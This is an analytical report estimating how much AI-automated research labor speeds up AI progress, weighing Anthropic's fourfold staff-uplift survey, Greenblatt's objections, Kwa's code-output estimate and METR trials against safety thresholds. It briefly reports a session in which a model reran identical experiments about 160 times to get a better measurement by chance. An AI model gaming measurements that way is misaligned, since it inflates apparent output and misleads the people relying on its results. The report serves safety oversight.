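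The second estimate depends more heavily on the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the regression only measures whether headcount moved with relative prices after adjusting for training compute, and it hardly did. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

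The ratio may be far from a third. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine. An error in the ratio would affect σ only if the ratio was wrong by a different factor in different years. If the ratio had tripled over the period in the example, the two estimates would be 2.5 and 0.26 instead of 2 and 0.5 (own calculation), so better data could widen the disagreement.

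Whitfill and Wu also repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Version | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

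The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is fair for the right-hand column, but in the left-hand column, calculating compute prices differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it can't rule out a σ below 1 either.

The choice of column greatly affects a safety threshold. If shares are equal and two-thirds of progress comes from algorithms, a fourfold labor speedup would make overall progress about 1.9 times as fast with a σ of 2.58, but no faster with a σ of 0. With a σ of 0.89, a labor speedup would help nearly as much as with 2.58, since doubling the pace of overall progress would require a sevenfold labor speedup, compared with a 4.5-fold one (own calculations).

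Whitfill and Wu have better data for the version that counts compute. But if that version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed σ, and it changed σ completely. In an earlier post about the work, they said they would choose the version that counts experiments if they had to pick one, but conceded that the extra term could make the estimate worse if both versions are wrong.

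Both versions could also fail because companies don't buy the cheapest mix of researchers and chips. One reader of the earlier post guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output by 50%, while doubling its chips would raise it by 18%. Yet Anthropic spent much more on chips. If that guess is roughly right, something other than wages and chip prices must be holding back hiring. For example, new staff take time to train, and a company may stockpile chips for research it expects AI to do later. Either would distort the regression's estimate of how research output depends on researchers and chips.

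Other papers don't easily settle the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but this σ describes how well one research task can replace another, and how well AI researchers can replace human ones. The model leaves out experiment compute, and the baseline value comes from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy. If the figure did apply to labor and compute, with equal shares, doubling overall progress would take a labor speedup of about 30 (own calculation).

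### Whether small experiments are enough

The two estimates differ over whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. How researchers test ideas gives some evidence on this.

Researchers who train large models report that a change that helps in small runs can stop helping, or even do harm, in larger ones, so they test promising ideas at several sizes before relying on them. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the main stage of training have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Some methods might not have shown any promise in a small model. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, was probably too weak for anyone to have developed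 today's reasoning methods on it, however many experiments they ran.

More efficient algorithms don't necessarily remove the compute limit. An experiment on a model of the old level of ability takes less compute, but the company can also train a more capable final model. Near-frontier experiments then need more capable models too, so they take as much compute as before.

Greenblatt suggests that a company could respond by making its final training runs 1,000 times smaller than it otherwise could, so that its chips could run many experiments close to full size. He estimates that this would set the company back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress. If algorithms then improved ten times as fast, the company would make up the loss in about five months (own calculation). At 2.5 times the old pace, which doubles the overall rate of progress under Greenblatt's constants, it would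 take more than a year and a half. Shrinking the final runs is therefore more useful after a very large speedup than when Anthropic's threshold would take effect.

In his note for Forethought, Davidson argues that labor can replace compute in AI research more easily than it can replace machinery in other industries. The usual comparison is American manufacturing, where one estimate puts the elasticity of substitution at about 0.7. If AI research had the same elasticity, and labor and compute had equal shares, unlimited labor would make software progress about six times as fast as today. Davidson finds any limit below ten times implausible, because a vast number of brilliant researchers could save a lot of compute by designing better experiments and writing more efficient code. A washing machine factory has few comparable ways to save on machinery.

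He also thinks the manufacturing studies measure the wrong kind of labor. They measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI could make researchers smarter or faster. Eight AI researchers in a survey he cites gave a median guess that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best. If labor and compute have equal shares and the chips stay the same, a sixfold speedup is impossible with σ below about 0.72 (own calculation). Eight guesses are thin evidence, but they conflict with a σ near 0.

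Economists tend to find a higher σ when they study longer periods, perhaps because companies eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have most of. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might make that adjustment in days or weeks. He also notes that the factory studies cover cases where the ratio of labor to machinery varied about twofold, while automated research could change the ratio of labor to compute by many orders of magnitude.

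Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. If he is right, scarce compute delays a 2x progress threshold but doesn't prevent it. The exact value of σ hardly matters for that threshold, but it would matter much more in the later stages of an intelligence explosion. Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that effective compute would grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

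The strongest reply is that getting better at choosing experiments itself takes compute, because researchers learn which ideas are worth testing largely from the results of earlier tests. An AI that has only just reached the level of human researchers would have no special source of good judgment. But it could read the record of every experiment the company had ever run, while each human researcher remembers only a fraction of them. It might therefore get better judgment from the same results, though probably only up to a limit.

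Davidson replied to the claim that only near-frontier experiments count by arguing that algorithms kept improving for a decade while the number of such experiments the world could run fell. But the relevant number is how many a leading company can run, and a few companies may have bought a growing share of the chips. The number of researchers also grew over the same period. If the added researchers made up for the missing experiments, that would support Davidson, because it would mean labor can replace large experiments.

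This makes a σ of exactly 0 hard to believe, but σ could still be 0.5 or 0.6. At those values, doubling overall progress would be impossible or extremely hard, even though small experiments could help a good deal.

### Slow, normal and automated companies

Greenblatt approaches the question by asking what would happen if researchers became slower. He compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute.

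| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company's after rapid hiring | Level of the world's best 100 |
| Chips (Nvidia H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated company represents one year at a company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. To them, the year would be like 50 years, but the chips would seem 50 times slower, so the table lists 50 years and a fiftieth of the normal company's chips. The slow company represents the reverse, with researchers who are 50 times slower and chips that seem 50 times faster.

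The slow company has a week to think and more chips than anyone could use well. Greenblatt guesses that the normal company would match the slow company's entire output in a tenth of a year or less. The step from the normal company to the automated one is at least as large in most respects, so he infers that the automated company should also make algorithmic progress at least ten times as fast as the normal one. His best guess is 20 times as fast.

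That guess fits the constants he uses elsewhere. In reply to a commenter, he notes that even with a harsh penalty for working in parallel, having 50 times as many researchers would be equivalent to a fivefold increase in speed. Multiplying this by the 50-fold speedup gives a labor speedup of 250. With a labor exponent of 0.55, algorithmic progress would then be 21 times as fast (own calculation). This calculation leaves out the higher quality of the researchers and applies the formula far beyond its intended range.

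The weak point is inferring the effect of speeding researchers up from the effect of slowing them down. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal shares, making researchers 50 times slower would slow progress about sevenfold, and making them 50 times faster would speed it up by the same factor. With a σ of 0.5, the slower researchers would cut the rate of progress about 25-fold, but the faster ones would not quite double it (own calculations). Someone could therefore agree that the slow company would make very little progress and still expect little speedup from automation.

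Greenblatt anticipates this and asks why today's mix of people and chips should be the point where extra labor stops helping. He imagines aliens who think 50 times slower than people and have the same amount of compute. They could make the same comparison about themselves, and the step to automation would look to them much like the step from the slow company to the normal one. They would be wrong to conclude that faster thinking would barely help, since people think faster than they do and get much more done.

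Companies balance spending on researchers and chips to get the most research for their money, which might make today's mix seem special. Greenblatt responds that the compute available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. If there were only a narrow range in which neither people nor chips were the bottleneck, he argues, the field should have left it long ago.

But the number of near-frontier experiments didn't grow ten-million-fold, because training runs grew too. If nobody had been allowed to run an experiment larger than AlexNet, the extra chips might have stopped helping because there weren't enough people to plan so many small tests. So the argument again depends on which of Whitfill and Wu's two equations is used. Taken to the extreme, it would imply that discoveries from small models are worthless for large ones, but companies still use methods that researchers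 first developed at much smaller scales.

Another commenter expected the slow company to make slower progress than the normal company, but by a smaller margin than Greenblatt's comparison suggests. The slow company would have 625,000 chips per researcher, and nobody today knows how to do research that way. The commenter argued that a company that had always worked with slow researchers and abundant chips would have automated much of its testing and learned to finish large training runs in a day.

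That is the best objection to his figure of ten, but it helps the other side less than it seems to. If companies can learn to manage with very little labor by using more compute, they may also be able to learn to manage with very little compute by using more labor, and that flexibility means a higher σ. The comparison therefore gives good reason to doubt that extra labor stops helping right where companies are today, but much weaker reason to expect a speedup of 20.

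### Whether AI progress could sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ in their model of the feedback loop between better AI and faster research. If experiment compute, one of the inputs to research, is scarce and hard to replace, each gain in capability adds less and the loop weakens.

They ask when the loop could keep accelerating progress with no further growth in staff or compute. The answer depends on the product of three numbers:

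return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

The return to research is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because both triple every year in their calibration. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index and estimate the last of the three numbers at 6.5. The remaining number, the gain in research productivity per index point, must then be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this requirement, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

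Their lower figure of 9% per point for recent models comes from a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which is 9% per point compounded over 16 points.

Scarce compute would lower the 9%, because the staff's figure probably describes their own work, not the output of the whole research process. If the figure is a labor speedup, it corresponds to a gain in research effort of 2.14 under Greenblatt's constants, or about 5% per point. With equal shares and a σ of 0.5, the result is about 3% per point (own calculations).

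A low σ would also make the 15% gain in research effort much harder to reach later. Starting from a labor speedup of 4, that gain requires a labor speedup of 5.2 under Greenblatt's constants. With a σ of 0.5, it requires a speedup of 11.5, and another 15% after that would be impossible without more chips (own calculations). Any self-sustaining acceleration would therefore end very soon after it began.

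A company can meet the 15% condition without meeting a 2x progress threshold, and vice versa. The 15% condition describes what happens if staff and compute stop growing, and it depends on how much the next improvement in AI will add. A 2x threshold depends on how fast progress already is, or soon will be, at a company that is still hiring people and buying chips.

Suppose research effort and training compute would each triple every year without AI. If each point on the index added a steady 9% to research effort, overall progress would eventually settle at about 2.3 times its pace without AI. The company would pass a 2x threshold even though its feedback loop could never sustain an acceleration by itself. If scarce compute cut the effect to 5%, overall progress would settle at about 1.4 times its pace without AI, well short of the threshold (own calculations). Conversely, a new model might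 push the effect above 15% while progress was still only slightly faster than before, so a company watching the pace would not yet see anything unusual.

Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki of OpenAI, call the evidence on compute mixed. They say the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They don't know whether experiments have to grow that way. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and more research might improve those predictions.

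The same paper gives a reason to distrust estimates of the return to research that look favorable to an intelligence explosion. The estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly. Some of the progress they credit to researchers may have been possible only because there were more chips, so the return could be lower once compute grows slowly. Most of the estimates also err in the other direction, because they leave out improvements made after the main stage of training.

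### An experiment that would narrow the range

AI companies could learn more about σ than outsiders can. Anthropic hasn't published the estimate behind its claim about how much labor it takes to double progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute, and compare how much progress the teams make. Because that is expensive, they suggest using AI agents in place of some of the people. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

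Doubling the labor is too small a change to distinguish between most of the possibilities. The table shows how much research a team would do compared with normal, assuming equal shares (own calculations).

| Change to the team | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the labor | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| Half the compute | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| A tenth of the compute | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

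If labor can't replace compute at all, even the survey of managers might show it. Distinguishing an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 from one of 1 takes a larger change in the ratio of labor to compute, and cutting compute is the easiest way to make one. A team with a tenth of its usual chips has the same ratio as a team whose researchers have become ten times as fast. The company can run this test without AI that good, and it can use the spare chips elsewhere during the test. The test would need to last several months, because a short trial would mostly measure how badly people cope with a sudden shortage.

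This would still not settle which of Whitfill and Wu's equations is right, because a team with few chips might find many improvements that work only in small models. To check, the company could let some teams keep all their compute but limit the size of any single experiment, then try those teams' best ideas in a large training run. If those ideas worked about as well as ideas from teams with no size limit, small experiments would be enough, and the estimate near 0 would lose most of its support. The large run is expensive, so the best time to do this is when the company is about to train a new model anyway.

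## The dispute over Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure

Until companies run tests like these, outsiders have little way to check how they convert a labor speedup into a progress speedup. In April 2026, Anthropic published the result of one such conversion but not the method. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a survey that asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them, compared with using no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. Yet Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. Doubling the pace of progress through productivity alone would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40x.

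Anthropic needed the conversion because its models had started to improve faster than their earlier trend, and it had to judge whether AI was the cause. It gave three other reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its pace. The people behind the main advances confirmed in interviews that AI had given them no significant help. Any help would have come from older models, not Mythos Preview. When staff claimed early on that the model had made a major research contribution, the contribution turned out to be real but smaller than they had thought, or of a different kind.

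Greenblatt objects to the point about older models. He argues that if weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up more.

Anthropic did not publish the survey question, the number of people who answered it, or the elasticity it used to convert their answers. It gave the progress multiplier only as "below 2×". The same card reports 18 participants for a different survey, so that number can't be taken as the sample size for the fourfold figure. That survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One participant thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

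### The exponent the claim implies

Anthropic's two published numbers are enough for a rough estimate of the missing one. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula with compute unchanged, the labor exponent is:

a = ln(algorithmic progress speedup needed) ÷ ln(labor speedup needed)

If all progress came from algorithms, a 40-fold labor speedup would have to double the rate of algorithmic progress, so the exponent would be ln 2 ÷ ln 40, or about 0.19. If a third came from training compute, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, and the exponent would be about 0.25 (own calculations). Greenblatt's exponent is 0.55.

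Anthropic may give training compute even more weight. Its policy from the same month includes an example in which training compute and algorithms contribute equally, so algorithmic progress has to triple. "Roughly an order of magnitude" is also imprecise, so the table shows the exponents for a range of readings (own calculations).

| Share of progress from training compute | If 2x progress needs 20x labor | If it needs 40x | If it needs 80x |
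|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| One third | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| One half | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

All of these are well below 0.55. But with an equal split and a 40-fold requirement, the exponent is 0.30, the lowest value Greenblatt calls somewhat plausible. Anthropic's claim therefore implies a low estimate of how much labor helps, but one that is not far outside the range Greenblatt allows.

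If two-thirds of progress comes from algorithms, doubling the pace of overall progress requires a 40-fold labor speedup under both a constant exponent of 0.25 and the CES formula with equal shares and a σ of about 0.6. The formulas differ for a fourfold labor speedup, which makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast with the constant exponent and about 1.5 times as fast with the CES formula (own calculations). Both results fit "below 2×", so Anthropic would have revealed a good deal about its view of the compute bottleneck by publishing the actual multiplier.

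Accounting for diminishing returns also gives a figure close to 40x, with all of Greenblatt's constants unchanged. His formula gives only the initial pace and leaves them out, but Anthropic cites them in the card as one reason why doubling productivity would fall far short of doubling progress. On Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, it would take a one-time labor speedup of about 37-fold for overall progress to average twice its old pace over the following year (own calculation).

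The match with Anthropic's 40x may be a coincidence, since the calibration is rough and Anthropic may have used a quite different model. But the calculation shows that two people who agree on the exponent could still differ sevenfold on the labor speedup needed, if one is asking about the first day and the other about the first year.

### Greenblatt's objections

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says he is very skeptical that doubling the pace of progress would take a labor speedup of about 40. His formula requires a speedup of only about 5.3. At 40, which is slightly beyond the range for which he offers the formula, overall progress would be about 5.4 times as fast as before (own calculation). He also understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply that a doubling requires a speedup of about 8, though he doesn't quote this figure from the Project. If two-thirds of progress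 comes from algorithms, a requirement of 8 corresponds to an exponent of 0.44 (own calculation), which is much closer to his value than to Anthropic's.

How close Anthropic was to its threshold depends heavily on how labor speedup is converted to overall progress speedup. If the fourfold figure was a true labor speedup, overall progress was already 1.75 times as fast on Greenblatt's constants, and would reach 2x at a labor speedup of 5.3x, a third higher. With his upper exponent of 0.7, Anthropic would already have been past 2x. The survey's answers varied widely, with a mean "on the order of 4×", and can't rule out a true value of 5.3x. On Greenblatt's constants, the survey therefore could not have shown that Anthropic was below the threshold.

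Greenblatt doubts the fourfold figure, so he does not think Anthropic was that close. He guessed, with low confidence, that the company's labor speedup was about 1.55, or about 1.75 for research engineering alone. A labor speedup of 1.55 would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast (own calculation). He believed Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question would also give an answer closer to 1.5 than to 4.

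He expected AI to be able to automate coding in about four years and to match people at AI research in about five. He says that if he came to believe in a true fourfold labor speedup, those estimates would fall to about 1.3 and 2.5 years. Most of the change would come from concluding that AI was already more capable than he had thought, and less from expecting faster progress afterward.

Greenblatt thinks Anthropic overstated the labor speedup and understated how much such a speedup would accelerate overall progress. These two errors partly cancel, and he agrees that overall progress was less than twice as fast. He would expect the company to reach 2x after a further 3.4-fold rise in its labor speedup, compared with roughly tenfold by Anthropic's estimate.

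Much of Greenblatt's criticism concerns disclosure. Anthropic had not publicly released the AI model, so outsiders couldn't try it on their own research, and the survey was nearly the only direct public evidence of how much it helped. He asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering it, and to say whether the survey had been quick and low-effort. He also wanted the company's leaders to give their own estimates of a clearly defined quantity such as the labor speedup. If Anthropic was basing safety decisions on its own model of how AI speeds up research, he thought it should publish that model, even informally, or let outsiders review it privately.

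He allowed that Anthropic may only have meant something more modest by the 40x claim, that progress would double around the time its loosely worded survey returned an answer of 40. He would not dispute that, but then the survey number would not correspond to any particular kind of speedup.

### A low exponent or a survey about tasks

If staff reported a labor speedup, Anthropic must believe that extra labor adds little to progress, at least over the period it was considering. If staff instead reported how much faster AI made particular tasks, Anthropic could largely agree with Greenblatt about compute.

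Anthropic's description of the figure can be read as referring to either a task speedup or a labor speedup. It warned that productivity uplift "on individual tasks" does not carry over one-for-one to research progress, which suggests a task speedup. But it also combined the uplift with "the elasticity of progress to researcher output", which is correct only if the uplift is a labor speedup. If the survey measured task speedup, the elasticity would also have to account for the step from faster tasks to more productive researchers, which would make it look lower.

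Kwa offers a way to estimate the size of that step. He assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI and that coding and other work combine according to a Cobb-Douglas formula, so the labor speedup is the square root of the increase in code output. If task speedups work the same way, a fourfold one gives a labor speedup of 2 and a 40-fold one gives 6.3. With Greenblatt's constants, these would make overall progress 1.3 and 2.2 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress would take a 28-fold task speedup (own calculations). That is close enough to "roughly an order of magnitude" that the dispute over the exponent could largely disappear.

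Several details suggest that the answers were too high as estimates of labor speedup. Staff first got an early version of the model on February 24, six weeks before Anthropic published the card, so they had little time to see whether the extra output was useful. The major contributions that staff claimed in the first weeks turned out to be smaller when examined. In one session that Anthropic describes, the model ran about 160 additional experiments, mostly by rerunning identical code to try to get a better measurement by chance. An estimate based on how long a person would have needed to run all those experiments would show a large speedup for work of almost no value.

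Follow-up questions might also have lowered the fourfold figure. Anthropic didn't talk with respondents to its 18-person survey to clarify what it was asking. It suspected that doing so would have reduced the number who called the model a replacement for junior staff, as had happened with the previous model. Anthropic doesn't mention any such conversations for the productivity survey either.

A month after the card came out, METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. METR's previous research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these. For that survey, Anthropic had at least privately given METR the list of questions and details of its follow-up with participants,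 according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

In November 2025, Anthropic had already reported a median self-reported uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x among heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, according to a comment by Hjalmar Wijk that wunan reposted in *wunan's shortform*. Wijk suspected that those numbers were inflated too. A mean so far above the median implies that a few people gave very high answers, which can easily happen if some respondents think of their most impressive task and others of their whole week.

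The geometric mean Anthropic used in April reduces the effect of very high answers, but it doesn't turn individual speedups into a speedup for the company. Suppose five people correctly report that AI speeds up their own jobs by factors of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The geometric mean is 4, but a project that would need equal time from each of them in turn without AI finishes only 2.6 times as fast with it (own calculation), because the person whom AI doesn't help takes as long as before.

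Greenblatt's 1.55 may instead be too low. Kwa calculates a labor speedup of 2.83 from the eightfold rise in code output that Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026, and every model he tried gave more than 2. He left out AI's help with work other than coding, and including it would raise the figure. But he also assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain. If useful code had risen only fourfold, his formula would give a labor speedup of 2.

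The table shows what each estimate would mean for overall progress if two-thirds of that progress comes from algorithms. The 1.75 figure is Greenblatt's, and the others were calculated for this report.

| Estimate of the labor speedup | Value | Overall progress speedup with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 | With the implied exponent of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess | 1.55 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
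| Kwa's calculation from code output | 2.83 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's survey, taken at face value | 4 | 1.75 | 1.3 |

None of the six combinations reaches a 2x speedup in overall progress. The dispute would have mattered much more for a threshold based on labor speedup. Anthropic would have crossed a 2x labor threshold according to the survey and Kwa's calculation, but not according to Greenblatt. It would have crossed a 3x labor threshold only according to the survey.

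The survey probably measured something closer to task speedup than to labor speedup. Anthropic's wording and the two outside estimates suggest this. The estimates disagree with each other, but both are well below 4. However, the evidence doesn't show that Anthropic's exponent is as high as Greenblatt's, because Anthropic could have asked a vague question and also believe that compute is a severe bottleneck.

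### What Anthropic reported afterwards

Anthropic stated its conclusions in the system cards for the next three models that reached or matched its frontier, but did not repeat the survey figure or the conversion.

| System card | Uplift figure | Finding on AI-driven doubling of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Geometric mean of about 4x | Below 2x; a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift |
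| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | None | "Well short" of a sustained doubling |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | None | "Short" of a sustained doubling |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | None | No sustained doubling, but very recent acceleration would be hard to measure |

Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, as Anthropic noted in the Opus 4.8 model card, so the company had less reason to reconsider.

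In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic said it combines direct estimates of productivity with data on how much staff use AI and what they produce. It said competition made it difficult to be fully open about these measures, and referred readers to the ones in *When AI builds itself*. The main measure published there is lines of code, which requires the same doubtful conversion into research output. Anthropic also said that AI was speeding up engineering work more than research judgment. One would expect this if large task speedups were producing a smaller labor speedup.

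Anthropic changed its wording from "well short" in June to "short" in July. It gave no number, so readers can't tell whether AI's contribution had grown or only the wording had changed. The company reported that its internal measures showed no jump when Opus 5 arrived. It also reasoned that staff would have adopted the model faster if it had been a large practical improvement for research.

A month later, Anthropic's August risk report described early signs of acceleration. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI was making its internal research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. This leaves some doubt about which speedup Anthropic meant, since "research" going twice as fast could refer to the researchers' work or to the resulting progress.

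In September's card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic added that its own use of AI had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress, though it saw no clear signs of dramatic acceleration beyond that rate. AI may therefore have been offsetting something that would otherwise have slowed progress. Anthropic redacted many of its leading indicators from the public risk report, so outsiders can't tell how large this contribution was.

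METR returned to the fourfold figure in its assessment of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic quoted in the same card, and suspected that staff might have overestimated their uplift from Mythos Preview. But METR had not examined Anthropic's method or made its own estimate, so its suspicion adds only a little to Greenblatt's. METR also expected Mythos 5.1 to provide more uplift than Mythos Preview, so the labor speedup had probably grown since April even if the April figure was too high.

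Events in November make the April conversion harder to defend. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, and METR reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the uplift it was seeing. For comparison, the uplift its staff reported had risen from a median of 2 to a geometric mean of 4 in the five months before the April card, though these figures are only loosely comparable because Anthropic surveyed different groups.

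A tenfold rise in seven months is possible but would have been extraordinary. AI may also have sped up progress in ways that a productivity survey misses, such as by getting more out of each experiment. This would not contradict Anthropic's April estimate, which covered only the effect of productivity. The announcement also relied partly on what Anthropic expected from future models, so the company's uplift in November could have been well below the level needed for a doubling.

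If METR's figure measures AI's contribution through faster researchers, Greenblatt's conversion fits it more easily. It would put Anthropic's labor speedup at about 5 in November, up from between 1.5 and 3 in the spring. That is still very fast growth, but it doesn't require a labor speedup of 40.

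## Which speedup can be measured in time to act

A threshold only works if the company notices crossing it in time to act. A company can measure code output or survey its staff every week, but turning those numbers into an estimate of progress takes several uncertain conversions. Finished models' scores measure progress more directly, but they arrive months after the research, and the company can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from AI.

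### A labor estimate from merged code

Kwa's July 2026 estimate of the labor speedup starts from the eightfold rise in merged code per Anthropic contributor. It gives his own view, and others at METR disagree with it. With half of researchers' time spent coding before AI, his Cobb-Douglas formula gives:

labor speedup = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The share of one half is roughly the median of the values people told Kwa were reasonable, and the result depends heavily on it. A share of 30% would give a labor speedup of 1.9, and 70% would give 4.3 (own calculations).

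The result depends much less on how easily code can replace a researcher's other work. Kwa also writes this as an elasticity of substitution, σ, separate from the σ between labor and compute. If code and other work are strong complements, extra code soon stops being useful, so researchers shift their hours to other things. Code output can then have grown eightfold only if AI made each remaining hour of coding enormously productive. If the two are close substitutes, researchers move nearly all of their time into coding, and a modest gain per hour is enough to produce eight times the code. The result changes little between the two cases because the much stronger AI in the first is nearly offset by the much higher value of extra code in the second.

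| σ between code and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labor speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Kwa dismisses the top row because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding. Anthropic could settle which row is closest by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

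The cancellation is partly luck, because it works best when code output has grown about 7.4-fold, which happens to be close to eight. If output reached 20 times the old level, a σ of 0.5 would give a labor speedup of 3.4, and a σ of 2 would give 6.0 (own calculations). The method would become less precise as AI wrote more code.

A bigger worry is that the eightfold figure may partly reflect longer code for the same tasks. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per completed task when they could use AI. Kwa's central figure, which he calls sketchy, is 1.83. Dividing eight by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code and a labor speedup of about 2.

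He doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the next quarter. AI was probably already writing most of the code in the first of those quarters, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the older ones, so most of the later growth should be real.

Kwa also considers the possibility that low-stakes code people would never have written by hand is worth only 5–20% as much as ordinary code. Researchers may write too much of it because coding with AI is fun. One commenter on Kwa's forum post said they could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

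Kwa estimates a labor speedup of about 2.5x from coding agents alone. His colleague Nate Rush accepts that 2x is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single metric. Rush points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the amount of useful code has grown only about 2.5-fold.

The table converts these possibilities with Kwa's formula and then Greenblatt's constants. The values 2.83, 3.22 and 1.77 are from Kwa, and the other conversions are this report's own calculations.

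| Assumption about the code | Labor speedup | Algorithmic progress speedup | Overall progress speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x, and AI also makes other work 1.3 times as fast | 3.22 | 1.90 | 1.6 |
| 8x, every line as useful as before | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.5 |
| 4.4x, after removing extra wordiness | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2.5x, on Rush's figures | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Anthropic's threshold applies to the last column, where no row reaches 2. It would be harder to judge whether a labor threshold of 2 had been reached, because that depends on how many of the lines are useful.

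The growth of the labor speedup is easier to estimate than its level. If AI code is wordier by a constant factor, that factor cancels out when comparing two quarters in which AI wrote most of the code. Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's output per person rose 3.2-fold, which implies that the labor speedup grew by a factor of about 1.8 (own calculation). Barely useful code doesn't cancel out in the same way, since people probably write more of it as it gets easier to produce.

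### What people report and what trials find

The cleanest way to measure a speedup is to randomize when people may use AI. METR did this in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, even though they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

That result is old, and METR has had trouble replacing it. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero.

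METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, which are the kind that would show a large speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long any one task took.

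Higher pay or shorter trials might help, but METR expects these problems to grow as AI improves. A company that relied on such a trial could lose its best measure of the labor speedup just as the speedup approached a threshold.

Records of past work avoid the recruiting problem, but they measure the speedup only on tasks that people gave to AI. METR (2026) estimated from the coding sessions of seven of its technical staff that AI cut the time on these tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these factors as a soft upper bound on the true gain, because people choose different tasks when they have AI. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own estimates, in which language models judge how long an engineer would have needed without AI.

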